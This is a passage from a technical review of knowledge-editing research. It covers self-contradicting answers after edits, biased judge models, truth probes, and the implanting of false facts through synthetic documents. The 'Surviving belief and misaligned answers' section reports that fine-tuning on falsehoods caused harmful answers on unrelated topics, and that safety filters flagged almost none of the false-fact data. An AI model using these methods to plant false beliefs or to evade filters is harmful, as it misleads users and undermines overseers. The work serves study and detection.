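These results also depend on which facts are edited. Ma and colleagues found that editing datasets mostly contain obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get hundreds of views a month rather than tens of thousands. For popular subjects, ROME's success on reworded prompts was about 14 points below its average. Standard tests may therefore understate how often edits to well-known facts fail to hold.

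### Contradictions within a single answer

By 2026, researchers had a stricter definition of this failure. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, call it epistemic dissonance, and a judge model reports it only if an answer meets three conditions:

1. It clearly states the new fact as true.
2. It later denies that fact explicitly.
3. It does not return to the new fact as its final answer.

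In one case, an edit changed cricket's country of origin from England to Australia. The edited model wrote that cricket was created in Australia, then that it was actually created in England, and gave England as its final answer. An answer that mentions Australia only to reject it does not count as a self-contradiction. The definition also leaves out some real contradictions, such as an answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then describes it as beside the Seine without denying that it is in Rome.

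Li and colleagues asked about each edited fact directly. They also used a more demanding prompt that offered the old and new answers as options and asked the model to describe the subject as well as choose. They varied the order of the options and of the instructions. The self-refutation rate is the share of edits for which at least one answer met all three conditions. It includes only edits whose new fact the model had stated in response to a direct question. These are the rates, in percentages, for one set of false facts from MQuAKE:

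| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA | 47.3 | 29.2 |
| MEMIT | 24.2 | 29.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 29.4 | 30.8 |
| WISE, which directs questions about edits to separate weights | 19.3 | 74.5 |
| CODE, the paper's own method | 6.5 | 5.8 |

Direct questions alone exposed self-refutation in 4.1% to 29.3% of edits to Llama, depending on the method, and the second kind of prompt exposed many more. Some conflicts appear only in response to particular questions, so no finite list of prompts can show that none remain. An edit counts as self-refuting if any answer fails, so the rate also rises with the number of prompts. If each of six answers independently had a 5% chance of failing, 26% of edits would count as self-refuting. Comparing two updates therefore requires the same number of prompts per edit.

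An update can also fail and still have a low self-refutation rate. When Li and colleagues removed one training stage from CODE, Llama's self-refutation rate fell from 6.5% to 0.9%, but its accuracy on the individual facts fell from 85.2% to 10.9%. WISE's high rate of 74.5% on Qwen is probably based on few successful edits, since Qwen's accuracy was only 23.2%, up from 19.8% before editing.

To investigate the cause, the researchers forced an unedited model to begin its answer with the new fact. After the forced opening "The answer is James Henry Breasted", for example, Qwen continued with an explanation that Breasted did not found Singularity University. Qwen retracted such openings in 95.6% of cases. When the prompt also included an invented news story explaining why the fact had changed, the rate fell to 6.6%.

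Li and colleagues conclude that self-refutation is an inherent flaw of overwriting isolated facts. The experiment is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the unedited model still stored the old fact and was right to correct opening words it had not generated. Edited versions of Qwen refuted themselves much less often, which suggests that the edits changed more than the opening words. The result does support describing an event that makes the new fact true, as EVEDIT does.

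CODE builds on this by training a model to answer without the story as it would answer with it. After the cricket edit, the model's answer was that documents from the 1790s proved the game's Australian origin. The answer no longer contradicts itself, but it is false and its evidence is invented. The test also doesn't check whether the model's answers still describe cricket as an English invention when the question is about village life in Hampshire.

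### When the judge rejects the new fact

Judge models are particularly weak at judging edited facts, because they have learned the old ones. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judge models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a different answer, which should have reversed the verdicts. Half the candidates matched the new reference and half matched the original, so random guessing would score 50%.

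These are the judges' accuracies on science questions, in percentages, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type:

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

Llama scored below chance because it often graded answers by its own knowledge instead of the reference. Its most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the replacement reference. The drop in score almost vanished when the replacement agreed with the judge's own mistaken belief, which suggests that the cause was a conflict between the reference and the judge's knowledge rather than a failure to follow the format. Plausible replacements caused fewer errors than random ones, and more detailed instructions or worked examples did not solve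 the problem.

If an edited model correctly answers "Rome", such a judge may mark it wrong because the judge learned that the tower is in Paris. The tester would then wrongly record a failed edit or a contradiction. Li and colleagues instructed the judge that scored their models' accuracy to ignore real-world facts, but Lee and colleagues' results suggest this may not be enough. A judge that only compares a model's answers with each other, as in the resampling experiment, should be less exposed to this bias because it has no reference answer to accept or reject.

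Stronger judges help, but it is risky to assume that their own knowledge doesn't bias their verdicts. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer questions using only a passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage made implausible claims that contradicted the model's knowledge than when the passage agreed with that knowledge. Grading is a different task, but it also requires the model to set aside what it believes. A tester can measure the problem by trying the judge on edited facts for which people have already checked the correct verdicts. Sun and colleagues avoided it by replacing free-text answers with multiple-choice questions, which need no judge.

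### Writing one answer and choosing another

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use multiple-choice questions to test whether an edit has changed a model's memory or only its output. They first let the edited model answer freely. Then they show it the old and new answers, sometimes with a third option for "uncertain", and ask it to choose one based on its own knowledge. If the model writes the new answer but does not choose it, they call this contradiction surface compliance.

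In tests on Llama 3 8B with 1,000 facts from zsRE, the edits corrected errors instead of implanting falsehoods. For example, the original model named Aubert as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit changed the answer to John Russell Hind. RLEdit and UltraEdit are two other methods designed for long runs of edits.

| Method | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|
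| No edit | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

If both columns cover the same facts, RLEdit must have produced surface compliance on at least 30.6% of them (72.5 − 41.9). AlphaEdit's totals do not imply any surface compliance, although it could still have occurred on individual facts. Comparing the probabilities of the old and new answers would not have revealed the problem. When the model completed the question after RLEdit, the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one, yet the model chose the new answer less than half the time.

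The usual scores were higher still because many evaluations use teacher forcing, which gives the model the earlier words of the correct answer as it predicts the next one. With teacher forcing, RLEdit scored 93.6%, and even the unedited model scored 45.7%.

The test shows that two ways of asking give incompatible answers, which is a contradiction whichever answer better reflects the model's memory. Gu and colleagues interpret surface compliance as evidence that the edit left that memory in place, but choosing an option is also an output, and the edit may not have reached whatever the model uses to compare two options. Option order had little effect on the unedited model, which chose the new answer 40.7% of the time when it came first and 38.4% when it came second. A tester should repeat that check on the edited model, because the edit could make it more likely to pick a particular letter.

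AlphaEdit's corrections were also easy to reverse. When Gu and colleagues added a passage supporting the old answer, the edited model chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model given such a passage. This suggests that the edit had made the model more dependent on the text it is given, although a model that follows a passage it has just read is not contradicting itself.

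### Editing the same fact again

Facts change more than once, and developers sometimes have to reverse an update. To test the effects of repeated edits, Gu and colleagues corrected the 1,000 facts, replaced the corrections with falsehoods, and then restored the corrections. After each round, they measured how often the model chose the answer from the latest edit.

| Method | After the correction | After the falsehood | After the second correction |
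|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

The second correction had the same targets as the first, but no method matched its first score. AlphaEdit, the most successful method in the first round, fell furthest below its earlier score. In the second round, many answers reverted to those the model gave before any edit, so the falsehood had weakened the correction without replacing it. A developer who saw only that the correction had disappeared might wrongly conclude that the falsehood had replaced it.

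Gu and colleagues attribute the incomplete recovery to residues of the conflicting edits. However, by the third round each model had received 3,000 edits instead of 1,000, and long runs of edits damage models even when the facts are unrelated. A fairer comparison would make 2,000 edits to other facts in the original model before applying a single correction. If that correction worked as well as it did in the first round, the conflict would explain the incomplete recovery.

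## Finding the old belief inside the updated model

Asking an edited model questions can miss an old belief that the model no longer states but still represents as true. Researchers therefore also use the model's activations to estimate surviving belief, the degree to which the model still represents the replaced fact as true.

### How a truth probe works

The most common tool is a truth probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

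1. The tester runs the model on statements whose truth is known, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and records the activations of one layer at the last token.
2. The tester subtracts the average activation, so that the data are centred on zero.
3. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, uses 70% of the statements to find the direction $w$ that best separates true from false.
4. The tester checks the probe on the other 30%.

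For a new statement with activation $a$, the probe's probability of "true" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot a}}.$$

The probability is 0.88 if $w \cdot a$ is 2 and 0.27 if it is −1. A simpler version skips the regression and sets $w$ to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

To test the tower edit, the tester applies the probe to "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". A probability of 0.1 for Paris and 0.9 for Rome would suggest that the new belief has replaced the old one. If both get 0.9, the model represents two incompatible claims as true. If Paris gets 0.9 and Rome gets 0.1, the activations conflict with the model's answers.

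Contrast-consistent search trains a probe without labels. It uses pairs made of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and looks for a direction that makes this loss small across all pairs:

$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Before training, the method subtracts the statements' average activation from each statement's activation, and does the same separately for the negations, so that the probe cannot succeed just by detecting the word "not".

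This removes the need for an answer key, but many properties besides truth reverse when a statement is negated, such as whether most people would say it or whether the fine-tuning documents asserted it. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the tester still needs a few known facts to decide. Because training pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, a sum near one is poor evidence that the model itself is coherent.

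### Implanting 24 false facts

The most thorough use of probes on updated models is in *Believe It or Not*, where Slocum and colleagues combined them with tests of behaviour. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | Conflict with what the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None in the training data |
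| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Conflicts with reports of the event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Conflicts with technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Conflicts with basic science or history |

The researchers implanted each fact in three ways. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For locate-then-edit, they split the description of the false world into single claims and wrote these into the model with AlphaEdit. The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning.

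Three tests measured whether the model used the false fact when the question didn't mention it. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models with the fact in their prompt or fine-tuning documents usually gave answers that fitted it, although they applied egregious facts less well in practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed, perhaps partly because a claim such as "the amendment passed by a surprisingly narrow margin" does not fit easily into a subject and an object.

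The researchers then challenged the models. In one test, they told the model in the system prompt that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions the fact caused. Models trained on documents mostly kept the implanted facts, except for some egregious ones, while prompted models often gave them up. One implanted fact was that Kansas voters had narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion rights protections in 2022. The prompted model first affirmed this. When the researchers attributed its answer to another model and asked what was false, it replied that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. The model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed.

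The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it in physics problems but rejected it when asked for a critique, so knowledge of the true law evidently survived in some form. However, asking the model to find what is false also suggests that there is an error to find. A useful control would be to ask the same model to criticise a passage stating the true law. If it rejected that too, the wording of the request would explain much of the result.

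More reasoning did not help models find such conflicts. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on six false facts and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens, how often it affirmed them barely changed. It switched between the false fact and the true one in at most 10% of its reasoning. In one case it recalled that 350°F was the common advice for cakes and still chose 450°F. It had kept the old fact as a claim about what people recommend, which does not contradict the new one.

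An updated model whose belief in an implanted fact weakens when it sees contrary evidence has not necessarily kept its old belief. A simulated web search that returned the true account substantially reduced belief in the implanted facts. But when the search returned the false account to the original model, its beliefs shifted to a comparable degree for most kinds of fact.

### What the ordinary and adversarial probes found

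Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on 200 true and false statements about general knowledge, using activations from layer 35 of the updated model. They turned multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact into pairs of statements, one with the true answer and one with the implanted false answer. They counted the implant as a success only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false.

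By this measure, prompting and synthetic documents both replaced the old belief for most facts apart from the egregious ones. But the prompted models had stopped asserting the same false facts when challenged, so a high reading does not show that a belief is stable. When the researchers added the system prompt warning of false training, the probe's readings fell more for prompted models than for those trained on documents. A tester should therefore apply the probe both in neutral conditions and under challenge. On ordinary chat exchanges, the probe often favoured the false fact even in the original model, which suggests that it worked poorly in that format.

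An ordinary probe uses a direction learned from general knowledge. A fact could look true along that direction and still differ from real knowledge along another. To look for such a difference, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained an adversarial probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The implanted true facts also came from synthetic documents, so a probe that only recognised synthetic training would have misclassified them.

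These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on every event after the training data ends and on three of the five events before that. In those cases, they found no linear difference between the false claims and real knowledge. The failures on later events are little evidence about whether old beliefs survive, because the model had no old belief to displace. The researchers also chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so the false version in which nothing happened was often more plausible to the original model. The failures on the three earlier events are better evidence that training can replace a belief.

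More generally, the probability that the original model gave to the false option predicted how well a false fact could be implanted, explaining around 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. Developers could measure this probability before training, as with the screens described earlier.

The opposite result, where the probe can distinguish a fact, is also easy to overinterpret. Slocum and colleagues warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". They broke down one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features that people can try to label. As expected, some of the features the probe relied on were active on false statements and conspiracy theories, but others were active on hypothetical scenarios or on words suggesting that something is normal. The synthetic documents contained far more words of surprise than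 ordinary web text, so the probe may have been detecting the documents' style. Such a probe might flag the tower's move to Rome even if the model represented it as true and surprising.

### Reading falsity as words

The falsity readout in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* translates the model's activations into words from its vocabulary and checks whether words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appear. It does this without training a classifier on true and false statements.

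The translation uses a Jacobian lens. For each layer $l$, the researchers fit a matrix $J_l$ that approximates how an activation $h_l$ in that layer affects the model's final state. They then apply the model's own last steps to get a score for every token:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l).$$

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix it normally uses to turn its final state into token scores. The readout counts how often words meaning "false" appear while the model processes an answer. If an edited model wrote "The tower is in Rome" while "incorrect" kept appearing in its middle layers, that would suggest it represents its answer as false.

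The original Qwen3-8B had a much higher readout when its prompt contained a false fact than when the prompt was empty. A model fine-tuned on documents about one false fact had a high readout for other false facts, but not for that one. This shows that the lens could still detect falsity in a fine-tuned model, and suggests that fine-tuning changed the status of that particular claim.

The researchers also trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document began with a tag stating its false fact, so that the model would learn to accept any fact placed in the tag. When the tag stated a false fact the model had never seen, the readout was about as low as for true facts. Yet the model gave up these new facts under pushback more often than models trained on a single fact did. A low readout, like the probe readings of prompted models, applies only to the moment it is taken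 and does not predict whether the model will keep the belief when challenged.

The general model also had a lower readout than the original model for false statements outside the tag. Either training on thousands of falsehoods made the model more willing to accept them, or it weakened the signal that the lens detects, and a word count cannot show which. Where a model would have rejected the false fact, the researchers had it process answers written by the model that accepts tagged facts. This kept words like "false" in the answer from inflating the count, but it meant that some models were processing text they would not have produced.

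This readout can detect that a model treats the new fact as false, but it doesn't show whether the model still holds the old one. A model might represent both Rome and Paris as the tower's location without "false" appearing for either.

### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

A probe can also measure beliefs that the update did not directly target. One researcher implanted three egregious falsehoods in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights. For each falsehood, the researcher wrote 20 statements that it would make more likely, along with their negations. One falsehood was that astronomers had found a new dwarf planet, and one of its statements was that schools had updated their science curricula. The table shows the average probability of "true" before and after training, calculated from the reported starting values and shifts.

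| Implanted claim | Model | The claim itself | Its likely consequences | Negations of those consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False cake-baking advice | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics varies with location | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
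| | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

The implanted claim became more probable in every run. Its consequences also became more probable in all three runs of the smaller model. In the larger model they did so in only one run, and two of the averages fell slightly. Updates to the larger model also changed unrelated beliefs less, so they were more contained, which protected those beliefs but limited the spread to the claim's consequences.

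These averages also allow a rough coherence check, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one, and so should their averages. In the 8B model, the totals were 0.87, 0.97 and 0.98 before training and 0.80, 0.88 and 0.88 afterwards, so all three moved further from one. In the 3B model, two of the three moved closer. The numbers are too small to establish a pattern, and the changes in the 8B model may come from the probe, because the probabilities it gave to known truths also fell.

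The researcher also tested each model on 40 simple statements unrelated to the falsehoods. In the original 8B model, the true statements averaged 0.90 and the false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. After training on false facts, the gap was 0.78, 0.73 or 0.67. After training on airline dialogues or general assistant conversations, it was 0.88 or 0.89. The researcher concluded that training on false facts makes true and false statements less linearly separable in the model's activations.

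The evidence that falsehoods caused the smaller gap is weaker than that comparison suggests. Training on mathematics, with no false facts, reduced the gap to 0.75, which is within the range for training on falsehoods. The larger losses in the 8B model also came from larger training sets, which ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 documents. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily make classification harder. If every true statement fell to 0.70 and every false one stayed at 0.03, a probe could still separate them perfectly.

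In contrast, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning five models on wrong answers made honest and dishonest conditions easier to separate. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Scores started between 0.725 and 0.838 and rose by 0.162 to 0.275. This does not directly contradict the earlier results, because a model can represent honesty more distinctly while representing individual facts less clearly. According to the paper, the probe may also be detecting traces of the fine-tuning rather than a stronger representation of honesty.

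Per-fact document training can do damage beyond the implanted fact. The study of the falsity readout asked models whether entities such as Hogwarts or the invented "Ondari River" were real or fictional. Models trained on a single false fact became much worse at telling real entities from invented ones, though their scores on three general benchmarks stayed about the same. A tester who checked only the implanted fact and overall ability would miss this decline.

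### Surviving belief and misaligned answers

An old belief that survives fine-tuning may also signal other problems. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied how such beliefs relate to emergent misalignment in *Knowingly Wrong*. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject makes it give harmful answers on unrelated ones.

In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. Their example answers for the location of the Eiffel Tower range from Madrid, through London, to floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest mathematics errors to over 60% after training on the worst.

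The trained models also contradicted themselves. Their free-text answers were about as wrong as those they had learned, but on multiple-choice questions their probabilities still favoured the truth. The truth probe became worse at separating the truth from the kind of answers each model had learned. A tester using only one of these measures could misjudge what the model believes.

The second experiment was closer to an ordinary update. The researchers started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly represented as true. These ranged from the result of the Brexit referendum to which ocean is the largest. For each one, they fine-tuned the model on questions and answers that stated a false version, then calculated

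$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{average probe score of true statements} - \text{average score of implanted statements}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts}}.$$

Suppose the Paris statements average 1.5, the Rome statements average 0.6, and scores on unrelated prompts have a standard deviation of 0.5. Surviving belief is then (1.5 − 0.6) / 0.5 = 1.8. If the two averages were reversed, it would be −1.8, meaning that the new fact had replaced the old one. Dividing by the standard deviation makes facts easier to compare, because a model with more widely spread scores would otherwise seem to have stronger beliefs.

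All the models stated the false fact in their answers, but those with more surviving belief gave more misaligned answers. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of unrelated questions and 0.77 on another. With only 12 facts, the true correlation behind the 0.77 could plausibly be from about 0.35 to 0.93. The model trained on a false fact about Pluto was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.96 without Pluto, so the first figure may be based on 11 facts.

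#### Two ways to teach the same falsehood

To see whether the framing mattered, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues generated the training answers for each false fact in two ways. For the instructed version, they prompted the model to answer incorrectly based on a false claim and never acknowledge that the claim was false. For the immersive version, the prompt described a world where the claim was true, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew this. They removed both prompts before training, so the model saw only ordinary questions and the resulting answers.

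The immersive version caused less misalignment for at least 11 of the 12 facts and brought surviving belief below zero in most models. This fits the results on synthetic documents, which also describe a world where the new fact is true, though Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test synthetic documents.

Content filters flagged almost none of the false-fact answers. For seven of the facts, the researchers screened 400 answers from each version with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and with GPT-4o as a judge of harm. Llama Guard flagged at most nine answers (2.25%) in any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most five (1.25%). The two flagged between 76% and 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. The filters were working as designed, since they screen for harmful content and a false statement about a referendum contains none.

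The researchers also tried persona vectors, which are directions in the activations associated with traits such as dishonesty. These detected falsehoods in both versions, but on average they did not show which version would cause more misalignment. Sycophancy scored higher for the instructed version on all seven facts, which could be a useful signal or could reflect the compliant style that the instructions produced.

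#### Correlation and cause

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that stating a fact while representing it as false causes the misalignment. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because they never varied surviving belief on its own. A falsehood about the largest ocean may be harder to implant than one about a recent event, and it may also be a more obvious lie. If training on obvious lies teaches a model to act like a dishonest character, the model could give harmful answers and still represent the truth accurately. Surviving belief would then result from the same change as the misalignment, without causing it.

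Comparing two framings of the same fact controls for differences between facts, but the answers still differ. A classifier that only counted words could tell the two versions apart 89.3% of the time, though it did little better than chance on a fact it wasn't trained on. Even when the old belief survived to the same degree, misalignment rose more slowly in the immersive models, so something else about the training also mattered.

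The first experiment also complicates the explanation, because misalignment there grew as the probe became worse at separating the truth from the trained answers, whereas across the 12 facts it grew where the probe separated them better. The datasets differ, so both results can be right, but the same probe reading cannot mean the same thing in both.

A stronger test would train the model on identical text and then weaken the old belief directly, for example by subtracting the component tied to it, as CoME does. If misaligned answers became less common while unrelated edits of the same size had no effect, that would be good evidence that the old belief helps cause them. For now, strong survival of the old belief is a reason to test a model's wider behaviour before releasing it. All the models in the study were Qwen or Gemma models trained with LoRA, so the relationship may not hold for other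 model families or training methods.

### Detecting that a fact was edited

Testers sometimes receive a model without a record of its updates. If they could detect which facts had been changed, they would know where to look for contradictions.

Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probe can serve as a classifier for detecting edits after a small change. They retrained it without the implanted true facts, so it could use any trace of synthetic training as well as any sign of falsity. It caught more of the false events set before the training cutoff, though it still largely missed two of the five, and it again missed all the events set after the cutoff. Such a classifier needs examples of known edits to learn from, and it may fail on editing methods that leave different traces.

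A tester with both the original and updated models can compare their activations. Slocum and colleagues averaged the difference over 2,000 ordinary web pages and translated the result into tokens. When they had trained the model on synthetic documents alone, many of the top 20 tokens related to the implanted fact, even though the web pages did not. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened this signal.

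Simple questions can also locate an edit, but they don't show whether the model believes the implanted fact. Models often revealed the fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, probably because the training documents presented it as surprising. When the researchers instead asked about recent training, models mentioned the fact at similar rates whether the question described the information as true or false.

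### Whether the probe still measures the same thing

All these comparisons assume that a probe measures the same property before and after training. Suppose its probability for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after fine-tuning. The model may have become less confident that the tower is in Paris, or fine-tuning may have rotated the direction that separates true from false, so the old probe no longer lines up with it.

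A tester can start by checking the old probe on unrelated facts in the updated model. If known truths also fall from 0.9 to 0.6, the drop for Paris is not evidence of a change specific to the tower. The tester can then train a new probe on the updated model and compare its direction with the old one. The researcher who studied neighbouring beliefs did this and found that the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and that the loss of separability persisted. A cosine of 0.8 is high in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it still corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, which is enough to change some readings.

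A shift that affects all statements equally is less of a problem. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe trained on plain text and applied to chat conversations. The direction still worked and only the overall level of the scores changed, so the researchers reported the gap between statements instead of absolute values. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the surviving-belief formula unchanged. However, the formula does not correct for a rotated direction, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues do not report whether they retrained their probe after fine-tuning. The falsity readout in the main results likewise uses a lens fitted only to the original model.

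Retraining the probe introduces another problem, which is that the probe can learn to predict the model's answers instead of the truth. The two nearly always match in the probe's training data, because a model answers most simple factual questions correctly. After the tower edit, the model answers "Rome", so a probe that had learned to predict its answers would give Rome a high probability even if the old belief had survived intact. Slocum and colleagues trained their ordinary probes on updated models with general-knowledge statements, so this could account for part of the agreement between their probes and the models' answers.

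*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates an extreme case. The researchers fitted a probe only in contexts where the model gave a prescribed answer that was always the reverse of the truth, so a probe that tracked the answer fit the data as well as one that tracked the truth. The probe passed the usual validation but failed in other contexts, although the truth was still present in the activations. Fitting it on a mixture of contexts, so that truth and answer varied separately, recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000 in the final layer. This required extra labelled examples, and it remains to be seen how well it works on other tasks.

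For an edited model, the equivalent is to train and test the probe on data that includes statements the model gets wrong, or prompts that instruct it to lie. The tester can also apply both the old and the new probe to both versions of the model to tell whether the probe or the activations changed. If the two probes agree on the original model and both give Paris a lower score after the edit, the activations have probably changed. If only one gives a lower score, the result depends on the choice of probe.

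No single set of statements is enough for this check, because a model may not represent truth as one direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on, but some transferred badly. One trained on a particular form of lying scored 0.28 on plain factual statements, so it ranked falsehoods above truths more often than not. Probes trained on all the kinds together did well on each. The training that turned base models into chat models also moved the direction for sycophantic lying further from the others. Fine-tuning can therefore change how one kind of truth relates to another, so a probe that still works on the locations of cities may no longer work on the claim that an update changed.

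## What a check cannot establish when knowledge is stored in weights

A check on a model's knowledge faces limits of logic, of access to the model's beliefs, of interpretation and of storage. Even with a perfect probe, one that always showed whether a model held a given sentence to be true, a tester would have to choose which sentences to test, and several sentences can conflict even when no two of them do. The logical limit would remain even if the tester had a full list of the model's beliefs, although it is mild for simple claims. Better tools could ease the limits of access and storage. The limit of interpretation depends partly on how the tester defines a belief.

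### Contradictions among three or more claims

After the tower edit, a model might hold these three claims:

- $A$: The Eiffel Tower is in Rome.
- If $A$, then $B$: If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is in Italy.
- Not $B$: The Eiffel Tower is not in Italy.

Every pair of them is consistent.

| Pair | How both could be true |
|---|---|
| $A$ and "if $A$, then $B$" | The tower is in Rome, and Rome is in Italy |
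| $A$ and "not $B$" | The tower is in Rome, and Rome is not in Italy |
| "If $A$, then $B$" and "not $B$" | The tower is still in Paris |

But all three cannot be true, so a tester who compared claims two at a time would miss the contradiction.

Conflicts among larger sets of statements can be even harder to detect. In an example from Almeida and Casals, John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, the two men are compatriots, and Massaguassú is in Brazil. Any three of these statements can be true together, so checking every pair and triple would miss the conflict among all four. The conflict also depends on an unstated rule that people have only the nationality of their country of birth. Without it, the four statements are consistent, since Pedro could have become Portuguese later.

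Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. These are the numbers for a list of 10,000 claims:

| Claims compared at a time | Combinations | Time at 1,000 checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 million | 14 hours |
| 3 | 167 billion | 5 years |
| 4 | 416 trillion | 13,000 years |

A satisfiability solver is a program that looks for a way to label each basic claim true or false that makes every statement on a list true. If such a labelling exists, the list is consistent. The solver doesn't try every labelling, since 10,000 basic claims have $2^{10{,}000}$ of them. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed labelling is quick to check but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

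The worst case is rarer than you might expect from that number, and solvers often handle industrial problems with very large numbers of claims. A program can always check a list in time roughly proportional to its length if every rule has the form "if these claims are true, so is that one" or "these claims cannot all be true". The tower claims fit these forms, but "Obama and Trudeau are both American or both Canadian" does not, because it leaves open which nationality they share.

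Rules with "every" and "some" belong to first-order logic. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved results which imply that no algorithm can decide, for every set of first-order statements, whether the set is consistent. A program that searches systematically for a proof of a contradiction will eventually find one if the statements conflict. If they are consistent, the search may never end, and the failure to find a contradiction so far does not show that none exists.

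A tester can avoid this by fixing the list of things that the rules are about. With 500 buildings and 200 countries, "no building is in two countries" becomes about 10 million simple rules, each naming one building and two countries, which a computer can check. Logic is therefore not the main obstacle for the ordinary facts that developers usually edit, provided that someone has such a list.

### Testing without a list of beliefs

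Nobody can list the facts a model holds by reading its weights. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) defines the side effects of an edit as the change across all the facts the model holds except the edited one. Collecting all those facts is "extremely challenging", so the method uses the triples in a knowledge graph instead. To save time, it tests only the triples closest in meaning to the edit.

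*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an interpretability project in which researchers extracted up to 33.5 million features from the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers expected even this list to fall orders of magnitude short of everything the model represents. A feature also isn't a claim, since one that responds to mentions of the Eiffel Tower doesn't specify where the tower is.

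There may be no complete list of what a model knows. A model can answer questions it has never been asked, such as whether the Eiffel Tower is nearer to the Colosseum or to the Louvre, and it may work out the answer only when asked.

For a small subject, a tester can ask every question on a list. Ten questions about each of 500 landmarks make 5,000 questions, and a program can find every contradiction among the answers. The check covers only those questions in those wordings. For a larger subject, the tester has to take a sample.

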